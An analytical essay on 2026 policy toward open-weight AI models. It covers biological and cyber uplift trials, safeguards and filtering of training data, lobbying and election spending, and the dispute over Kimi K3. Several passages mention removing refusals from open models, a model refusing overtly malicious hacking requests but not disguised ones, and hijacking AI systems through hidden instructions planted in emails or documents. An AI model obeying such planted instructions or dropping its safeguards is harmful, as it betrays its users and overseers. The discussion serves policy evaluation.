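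Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This does not show that AI was useless, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of its members reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

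Even a modest multiple matters if the possible harm is large. In the invented example above, p₀ was 0.1%. Multiplying it by 1.4 would add $0.8 billion of expected harm a year, and multiplying it by 2.62 would add $3.2 billion. But the trial cannot show that its ratio applies to a whole attack, because the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the steps as separate exercises.

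The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading closed labs, was one of the trial's two funders. Those labs would have gained more from an alarming result than from this one, so their funding is little reason to doubt it.

The models in the trial are also old. If open models lag closed ones by three to ten months, they probably reached the general level of mid-2025 closed models by spring 2026. The result is a rough guide to the open models of that time but a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some obstacles came from the models' weaknesses. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer such errors. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Hong and colleagues warn against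 using their estimate as a worst case.

Tests of advice give more alarming results than tests of laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-experts drew up plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts graded them. An unreleased model's help met or approached the study's threshold for concern, most notably in the radiological plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so this study also measured advice rather than action. The developer responded by retraining the model and updating its content filter. If it had published the weights, anyone could have run the model without the filter.

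### Safeguards that survive modification

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without stating a malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI reported no refusals on its own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, but the difference matters little for an open model, since users can remove its refusals.

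Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that customers can also undo safety training on closed models when the owner sells a service for customising them. This weakens the contrast between open-weight and closed models, but the owner can still inspect customers' requests or stop offering the service.

The most promising lasting safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such models resisted harmful retraining far better than models corrected after training, and did as well on unrelated tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update by an international group of experts, also judged filtering more robust but called the techniques as a whole immature. A user can still supply the missing information in a document, and researchers do not know exactly which material produces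 which ability. Filtering may work better for biology than for computer security, because it is hard to see how a developer could leave out hacking but keep programming.

Other methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model or make the model resistant to retraining. So far they have tended to hide the knowledge, and further training can bring it back. A newer idea, shown only on a small scale, is to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model and publish only the rest. If this worked for large models, it would remove much of the argument for withholding weights and much of the closed labs' advantage in safety.

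### Defenders and attackers

The companies that signed July's open letter argue that broad access helps defenders, and Amodei doubts it. Both sides have evidence from software. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help, but the Firefox result shows that attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. The remedy is to deliver updates faster, so whether defenders or attackers benefit more depends on how quickly people install them. A large bank may take days, and a small hospital may take months. Kimi K3 seems best suited to attacking weakly defended networks like the hospital's.

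The benefits of openness should also be measured against what closed models already provide. Many defenders can already use closed models, so an open release helps them only by what it adds, such as lower cost, privacy and freedom from mistaken refusals. Closed labs could reduce mistaken refusals by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer safeguards, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

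Broad access to powerful models probably adds less to defence in biology than in software, because defenders in biology cannot send everyone an update. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei cites the American programme to develop Covid vaccines as an example of how slow defence can be. Some defences are faster, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders, but they do not depend on everyone having a powerful model. Vaccine developers are also few enough for an AI lab to vet. Restricting access would still hurt researchers in poorer countries more than most.

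Biological attacks present more obstacles than computer attacks because they require materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. They are less likely to succeed but could do far more harm. The case for withholding weights therefore seems stronger in biology once a model can give attackers real help, but the evidence that open models can help is currently better for computer attacks.

Amodei wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. Testing can establish what a model lets an attacker do, but not how fast hospitals install updates or how well DNA companies check their orders.

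### Which restriction addresses which risk

| Restriction | Risk it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American open releases | Misuse of American models that are ahead of foreign ones | The best open models are Chinese |
| Licensing or mandatory testing | Release of a model whose dangers the developer missed or ignored | Little power over foreign developers |
| Liability | Careless release | Foreign developers may be out of reach |
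| Limits on business use, procurement bans, official warnings | Flaws in models that companies and agencies run | Attackers ignore them |
| Chip export controls | Training of more capable foreign models | No effect on models already published |

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do little about misuse, as Amodei points out. He is arguing against a measure that would protect his company from competition, which makes the argument more credible. Such a ban could still reduce the risk of someone hijacking an AI system by planting hidden instructions in an email or document it reads. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open models but easier than American closed ones. That might justify a security standard for sensitive government systems, but it should apply to models from every country.

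Foreign alternatives undermine limits on American releases, as they undermined encryption controls. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 84 days ahead of Ergo, so an attacker who could not download Ergo would use a better Chinese model. The safety case for banning American releases therefore fails at its last step, even if every claim about the danger is true. That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights or an American open model overtook theirs.

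Mandatory testing has the advantage of singling out dangerous models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, which shows that outsiders can run at least a preliminary test between a model's launch and the release of its weights, but the institutes had no power to delay the release. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to include China, and thinks this may be possible because the Chinese government does not want AI-designed biological weapons either.

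A developer can also delay releasing the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay may have given defenders time, but it did not make the published model harmless, since Epoch AI's Firefox attacks used the same model.

Chip controls act earlier than any of these measures, because they limit training. Amodei favours them, along with action against large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would allow. His main reason is to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, a concern that applies equally to open and closed models. He also expects the controls to reduce misuse indirectly. Unlike his argument against a ban on business use, this one benefits his company,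 because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

Gomes objects that DeepSeek built its R1 model despite export controls, and that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. These cases show that the controls can be evaded, but neither they nor the present lag of Chinese models shows how capable those models would be without the controls. The controls also slow the training of harmless models along with dangerous ones. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

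### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use to where nobody can monitor it. If Gomes is right, such a restriction could leave officials knowing less about how the models are used without making anyone much safer.

The evidence for it is mostly indirect. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that workplace bans are imperfect, but the survey covered AI tools in general, and the figure doesn't measure how many employees obeyed. If a ban stops 80 of 100 users and the other 20 hide their use, it has reduced both use and visibility. Chip smuggling also shows evasion, but a model is much easier to copy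 than a chip, and smugglers' sales don't show how many buyers gave up. Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025. These accumulated without a ban on open weights, so they can't show what a ban would do.

Gomes would build supervision into the hardware instead, with chips that can verify and record what they run. This would cover both open and closed models, but Gomes acknowledges problems with older chips, large-scale verification and civil liberties. It would also take years, during which people could keep running published models on the chips they already have.

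The argument is strongest against a rule that stops American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models. Those companies can watch for misuse, and under such a rule some of their customers would move to foreign hosts that might not. The argument is much weaker against limits on downloading, because no host monitors someone who runs a model on a private computer.

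## What AI lobbying records show and leave out

American law makes lobbyists report their spending, and anyone can look up the totals. Critics of the leading closed labs sometimes treat this spending as a sign that the labs want to keep rivals out. But the reports don't include the positions a company took, so they are a poor guide to what it wants from a rule on open weights. Letters, comments on proposed rules and endorsements of bills are more useful because a company has to take a side in them.

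### One company's report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists, and lobbying firms that work for clients, to file a public report every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives a single total of $890,000, names four lobbyists, and lists their work under three headings, which are computers, copyright and science. The entire description under computers is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". On those topics the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate and the White House, and under science they also contacted the Commerce and Labor departments.

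Companies don't have to state on the form which side they took, so a lobbyist seeking to ban open models and one seeking to protect them could file identical reports. Companies also don't have to name the officials their lobbyists met or break down their spending by topic. The report would look the same whether OpenAI spent $800,000 of its total on copyright or almost nothing. Companies can also choose among three accounting methods, which rest on different legal definitions of lobbying, so their totals may not be strictly comparable.

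Longer lists of topics in lobbying reports show little about how much of the work concerned AI. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier gives the example of a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to a lobbying firm in late 2024. The firm's report lists AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and patents, among other topics, but doesn't show whether AI took up most of the firm's time or very little of it.

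Some paid influence never enters these records, because a firm can advise a client on strategy or messaging without registering as its lobbyist. TurbineOne, a defence company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its message on AI, and nobody has to disclose the fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### Do the filings mention open weights?

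Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is far more detailed than OpenAI's. In the computers category alone, it lists 25 matters, including child safety, health care, energy, military procurement and the effect of AI on jobs. Three mention distillation and several concern export controls, but none mentions open weights or open-source models. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for January to March also lists distillation but not open weights.

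Distillation is relevant to open-weight models because American officials accuse Chinese developers of using it to build theirs. Advocates of openness told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict open-weight models generally, including those whose developers copied no one. But a company can object to rivals copying its product without wanting to restrict open models, and Anthropic's reports don't show what its lobbyists asked for.

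Descriptions of other companies' filings are no more informative. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, lists OpenAI's topics for the first quarter of 2026 as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. Nvidia lobbied on changes to export controls in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's report covered digital services taxes, election integrity, encryption and free trade agreements, among many other topics, according to an extract from Quiver Quantitative (2026). Andreessen Horowitz has lobbied consistently on export controls, copyright and safety, according to cainhillier.

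The absence of the words "open weights" from Anthropic's two reports proves little, because the company lists "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which would cover almost any bill about open models. The reports also end in June, before the public argument over Kimi K3 began in July. They don't establish whether Anthropic campaigned against open weights.

### How much the companies spend

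The closed labs' spending has risen quickly from a low base. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million (Fortune, 2026). By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). The table combines these figures with Nvidia's spending, from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and annual totals for the larger companies, from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

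| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | 1.25 |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | – | 2.69 |
| Google | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.4 | – |
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.08 | 5.99 |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

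POGO's figures don't match the table. An increase of 23% to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may be adding what outside lobbying firms reported to what the companies reported themselves. Comparing its third-quarter total with the table's second-quarter figures would show a 70% jump, mostly because the two were counted differently.

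Totals for all AI lobbying are even less precise. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. It searched the firms' reports for keywords, including robotics and driverless cars, and counted the full amount of any report that mentioned AI even once. By that method, all of Microsoft's $60,000 payment would count as AI money. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had called a record for the end of that year. The method or the data must have changed between the two reports.

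Counting lobbyists instead of dollars has similar problems. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% three years earlier. But most of them also lobby on other issues, and their clients include hospitals, retailers and a maker of tax software. The count also misses lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" in their filings when they meant data centres.

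### Which side spends more?

In the second quarter of 2026, companies that sell closed models spent more on lobbying than those that gain from open ones only if Microsoft is counted on the closed side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent $6.74 million between them, while Nvidia and Meta, which built much of its reputation in AI on models anyone could download, spent $7.24 million. Microsoft spent another $2.69 million. It signed July's letter in defence of open weights, which would put the open side ahead by $9.93 million to $6.74 million. But it also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and if it is counted as a closed company for that reason, the closed side leads by $9.43 million to $7.24 million. Google publishes some open models too, and much of Meta's lobbying money goes on children's safety, privacy and tax.

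The closed labs also don't employ the most lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady list the 31 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Amazon 48, Andreessen Horowitz 42 and Nvidia 28, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Companies with an interest in open models are therefore well able to defend them, as Olson's theory of small groups would predict. This makes it harder to believe that closed labs could get a ban just by outspending everyone else. It does not show that they haven't tried, because a small sum spent on one clause can matter more than a larger one spread over 25 topics.

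An increase in spending also doesn't show what the spending was for. In early 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and its lobbying topics include procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline for a time. Either dispute would have given the company good reason to hire lobbyists even if open-weight models didn't exist. A lab that sincerely expected a catastrophe and a lab that wanted to get rid of cheap rivals would both spend more while Congress was drafting AI bills. Higher spending is about equally likely under both explanations, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of which is right.

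### Money for elections

The sums spent on elections are much larger. Most of the money goes through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given to super PACs, and to other groups that can hide their donors, before the November 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, the OpenAI executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center advocates limits on political spending and argues that the industry is drowning out ordinary voters.

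The donors have different aims. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the largest group, had $125 million by February, much of it from Brockman. Andreessen Horowitz is another major funder of the group, which supports candidates who favour light regulation and opposes sponsors of state safety laws. Meta finances its own groups with $65 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI, and gave another $20 million in July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the company also has a conventional political action committee, which employees fund voluntarily with up to $5,000 each a year.

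The two camps spent against each other in a Democratic primary in New York. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable models. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost.

This division is not between supporters of open models and supporters of closed ones. Brockman is president of a company that sells closed models, and Andreessen Horowitz has defended open ones for years, yet both fund Leading the Future. They disagree with Anthropic about how much regulation there should be, and that disagreement seems to have mattered more to them than who may publish weights. As of February, most of Leading the Future's advertisements had not mentioned AI, so they reveal little about what the donors want.

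People who distrust the industry draw opposite conclusions from the money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". James Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, thinks AI companies benefit from regulation because it hinders their competitors. Anthropic's $40 million shows that Steinhauser exaggerates. Lewis may be right that companies benefit, but the size of a donation can't show whether the donor gave it for that reason.

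### What businesses put in their public comments

Companies do explain their positions in written comments on proposed federal rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a University of Washington study published in November 2026, examined the evidence in these comments. The researchers selected 40 federal requests for comment on AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. They collected 13,698 comments, then removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked a sample of the results by hand.

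Businesses cited sources less than most other organisations did, with about four citations in a comment of typical length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as much in comments of the same length. The difference was widest for research articles. Universities cited these about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited laws over three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to them.

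The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others, as food companies have done in consultations on public health, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, only ten of which were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, but this rests on only 117 citations.

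The study concludes that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. That conclusion is reasonable for citations but doesn't cover everything a company knows. A lab that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, and officials would still have to rely on its account. A company's technical report may also count as a website if it is on the company's site. The researchers did not record what each commenter asked for, and could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not produced a rule. Companies may also be less careful about evidence in lobbying meetings, which leave no text to study.

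### What companies asked for in writing

Two federal inquiries drew comments that bear directly on open weights. In one, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in early 2024 whether the government should restrict them. OpenAI replied that open releases and paid access could both spread the benefits of AI, but that paid access had let it find and cut off hackers linked to foreign governments, which would have been impossible had it published the weights. Meta, which was then releasing the weights of its best models, argued for openness. Each company's recommendations largely matched its existing business practices.

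OpenAI went further in March 2025, in its response to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and proposed that the United States and friendly countries ban Chinese models that threatened privacy and security. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for the government to test American and foreign models for national security risks.

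OpenAI's proposal is better evidence of its motive than any lobbying total, because it specifies a restriction that would have removed a competitor. It still doesn't settle what that motive was, since many officials with no commercial stake held the same view of DeepSeek. Anthropic requested testing that would have applied to its own models as well, but its request for chip controls served its own interest.

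By 2026 OpenAI had softened its public position on openness. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness", and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The company had backed a June 2026 executive order that set up such evaluation as a voluntary process, and had worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project. Developers can submit a model for a cybersecurity review of up to 30 days before release. OpenAI has not explained how open models would fit into its preferred framework, so its support for openness commits it to very little.

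### Positions on state laws

State bills offer a better test because companies have had to respond to specific wording. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down models under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements.

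Massachusetts lawmakers were considering two versions of an AI bill in the summer of 2026. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with published results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Some weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, Axios reported.

| Company and business | SB 1047 | Later state laws and bills | Where position and interest diverge |
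|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sells closed models | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed SB 53 and the stricter Massachusetts version; supported the RAISE Act | Accepted tests and penalties that would cost it money |
| OpenAI: sells closed models, publishes some weights | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of SB 53; supported the RAISE Act once it was law; endorsed the milder Massachusetts version | Opposed a bill that threatened open rivals |
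| Meta: earns money from advertising, published its leading models at the time of SB 1047 | Opposed | Finances its own election groups | No clear divergence |
| Andreessen Horowitz: invests in AI start-ups | Opposed | Helps fund the group that attacked a sponsor of the RAISE Act | No clear divergence |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the view that closed labs support every rule that hurts open models. Developers who published weights were among the bill's loudest critics because they feared liability for what strangers did with their models. OpenAI could have let the bill pass and hurt its open competitors, but it seems to have cared more about avoiding new duties of its own. This fits what Wei and colleagues found in their interviews, where most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules.

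The Massachusetts bill is more informative still, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose different versions of it. Both companies sell closed models and would gain if open ones became harder to publish, so that shared interest can't explain their different choices. Those choices must have another cause, such as different beliefs about the danger, different reputations to protect, or different estimates of what the tests would cost.

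Anthropic's position is some evidence of a safety motive, since a company rarely asks for penalties against itself. But the position may also serve Anthropic's interests, because testing every six months could burden newcomers more than a company that already tests its models heavily. On the other hand, Anthropic asked for a weaker version of SB 1047, which a company trying to keep out competitors would have had less reason to do.

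### Mistral and the European exemption

Developers of open models ask for favourable rules too. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its first models in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who held shares in the company and advised it, campaigned publicly for lighter rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, without penalties at first.

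Mistral got part of what it wanted. The final law imposes binding duties on general-purpose models, and its partial exemption for open-source models does not cover those powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. In February 2024, a few weeks after the member states approved the text, Mistral launched its most capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. This infuriated some members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect an independent European champion of open models.

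The change of strategy does not prove that Mistral's earlier arguments were insincere. A start-up can believe in openness and then discover that it needs revenue, much as the model by Qiu and colleagues would predict. Mistral's influence on the law is also hard to determine, because the French and German governments had their own reasons for wanting European AI companies to succeed. But the exemption depends on the model rather than the company, so Mistral Large, which is closed, did not qualify. An exemption for Mistral by name, or for all European start-ups, would have covered it.

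## The 2026 dispute over Kimi K3

Lobbying reports don't include which side a company took, but in July 2026 the largest American AI companies had to take sides in public. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, and for the next eleven days officials, investors and chief executives argued over whether to restrict models like it. The federal government had already restricted two closed models that June.

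### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person, even one in the United States, access to Fable 5 or another model, Mythos 5. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls the licence requirement the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

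Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried officials. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it took good tools away from defenders. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the models were offline for nearly three weeks.

Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis of statements, articles and social media posts from that year. About five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

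The count shows that Anthropic talked about danger far more than OpenAI did, but not that this led officials to act. Axios gives a more specific cause, a security vulnerability that the White House had flagged and whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. Years of warnings may have made officials quicker to believe the vulnerability was serious. If so, the warnings cost Anthropic three weeks of sales of its best models. That weighs against the view that the company exaggerates danger to attract customers, but doesn't refute it, because a marketing strategy can backfire.

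The order worked against Anthropic because a closed developer can obey it. Zhipu, or Z.ai, launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%. That same week, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of federal agencies had approved adding those firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. The government had thus stopped an American company from selling its best models while sparing many Chinese firms, including a leading open developer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if closed labs controlled federal policy.

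### Ball's post and Sacks's reply

K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website coding, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Moonshot had its own reasons to want attention. It told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in thezvi's *On Kimi K3*.

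Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, responded with a widely shared post. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because free models leave the leading labs with less profit to invest in better ones. He also argued that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He caused the most trouble by writing that he suspected the Trump administration would eventually realise that "its best strategy would be to create significant regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open models. Regulatory risk can deter businesses from using a legal product because they fear it may later be restricted.

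it-daily's *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3* treats Ball's sentence as a demand, while Stout treats it as a prediction. Grammatically it is a prediction, since it begins with what Ball suspects officials will do. But people can only realise something that is true, so the wording implies that Ball agreed this was the best strategy, at least for an administration with those aims. He may not have shared the aims, and Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models. The sentence is best read as a prediction that also expresses some approval of the strategy.

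There was a legal reason to expect such a strategy, since a ban might fail in court and a vague threat could discourage businesses more reliably. Stout explains that putting a developer on the Entity List does not stop Americans from downloading its published model. The emergency powers law that a president might use for a ban exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

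Whatever Ball intended, officials were considering action against Chinese models before his post. According to an Axios report quoted by Interconnects, in 2025 they considered adding Chinese labs to the Entity List and issuing a security advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The House inquiry into these models began on 29 April 2026, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) already named Moonshot.

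David Sacks replied that "weaponizing regulatory uncertainty as a competitive tool should be completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed labs of using the state against open competitors. Sacks invests in AI and co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a separate statement to Axios about K3, he warned against controls fuelled by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He had an actual proposal to object to, since Anthropic had proposed about five weeks earlier that the government be able to block models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. But Ball's sentence is poor evidence that the closed labs shared a plan, because it came from one OpenAI employee and the company's spokesperson defended openness.

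### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation. He had a commercial reason to disagree, since the accusation invited tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

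The dates cast some doubt on Fable's role in K3. Between Fable's launch on 9 June and K3's on 16 July, the public could use Fable for only about two and a half weeks, because the export order kept it offline for the rest. In that time Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers, train on them and test the result. It could have copied earlier Claude models over a much longer period. Anthropic had said that Moonshot and two other Chinese labs collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation may therefore have helped K3 even if Fable contributed little. The newsletter Interconnects described Fable's contribution as relatively small at most, but it also signed the open letter that followed.

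### The letter and Amodei's answer

The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July. Axios says Huang led it, while Willison says Microsoft shepherded it (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The Next Web counted 25 companies on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, and the list later grew to 235. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. By Monday, Anthropic was the only leading lab that had not signed, and Sacks wrote that the rest of the industry should watch the company "like a hawk".

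Amodei published his statement that day, 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asked instead for tighter limits on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. The table compares what the main participants wanted with what they stood to gain.

| | Commercial interest | Main stated reason | Earlier position | What it sought in July |
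|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips that run free models | Competition, customer control and defence | Lobbied on export controls | No premature restrictions; more computing for start-ups and researchers |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models, publishes some weights | Wider access, with national rules | Proposed banning risky Chinese models in 2025 | A national testing framework; later, the letter's requests |
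| Google | Sells closed models, publishes some weights | The letter's reasons | Asked the EU to spare open-source software | The letter's requests, after first not signing |
| Anthropic | Sells only closed models; possible victim of copying | Authoritarian military power, then misuse | Had asked for chip controls and testing in 2025 | Chip controls, action on distillation, mandatory testing |
| Sacks | Invests in AI | Winning the race with China | Light regulation | No federal approval before release |

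### What interest does not predict

Nvidia and Sacks took the positions you would expect from their interests, so their support is weak evidence that the letter was right. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so they had a reason not to sign, and at first they didn't. They changed their minds over a weekend when their absence became a news story, although there is no public sign that the evidence about K3's dangers changed. The most likely explanation is that they wanted to avoid criticism, and they had little to lose by signing because the letter doesn't require anyone to publish a model.

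OpenAI's signature also conflicts less with its 2025 proposal than it seems to. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still want to ban Chinese models, as long as it did not think such a ban premature. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* argues that the administration had never objected to openness itself, only to models from Chinese companies. If so, the letter mostly defended openness against an attack that officials were not making.

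If Anthropic were acting only out of self-interest, we would expect it to support a ban on business use of Chinese models, which would have hurt a cheap competitor and done Anthropic almost no harm. Amodei rejected the ban. But Anthropic gave up little as a result, because the ban might well have failed in court, according to Stout's account of the law, and two of Amodei's own proposals would slow Moonshot anyway.

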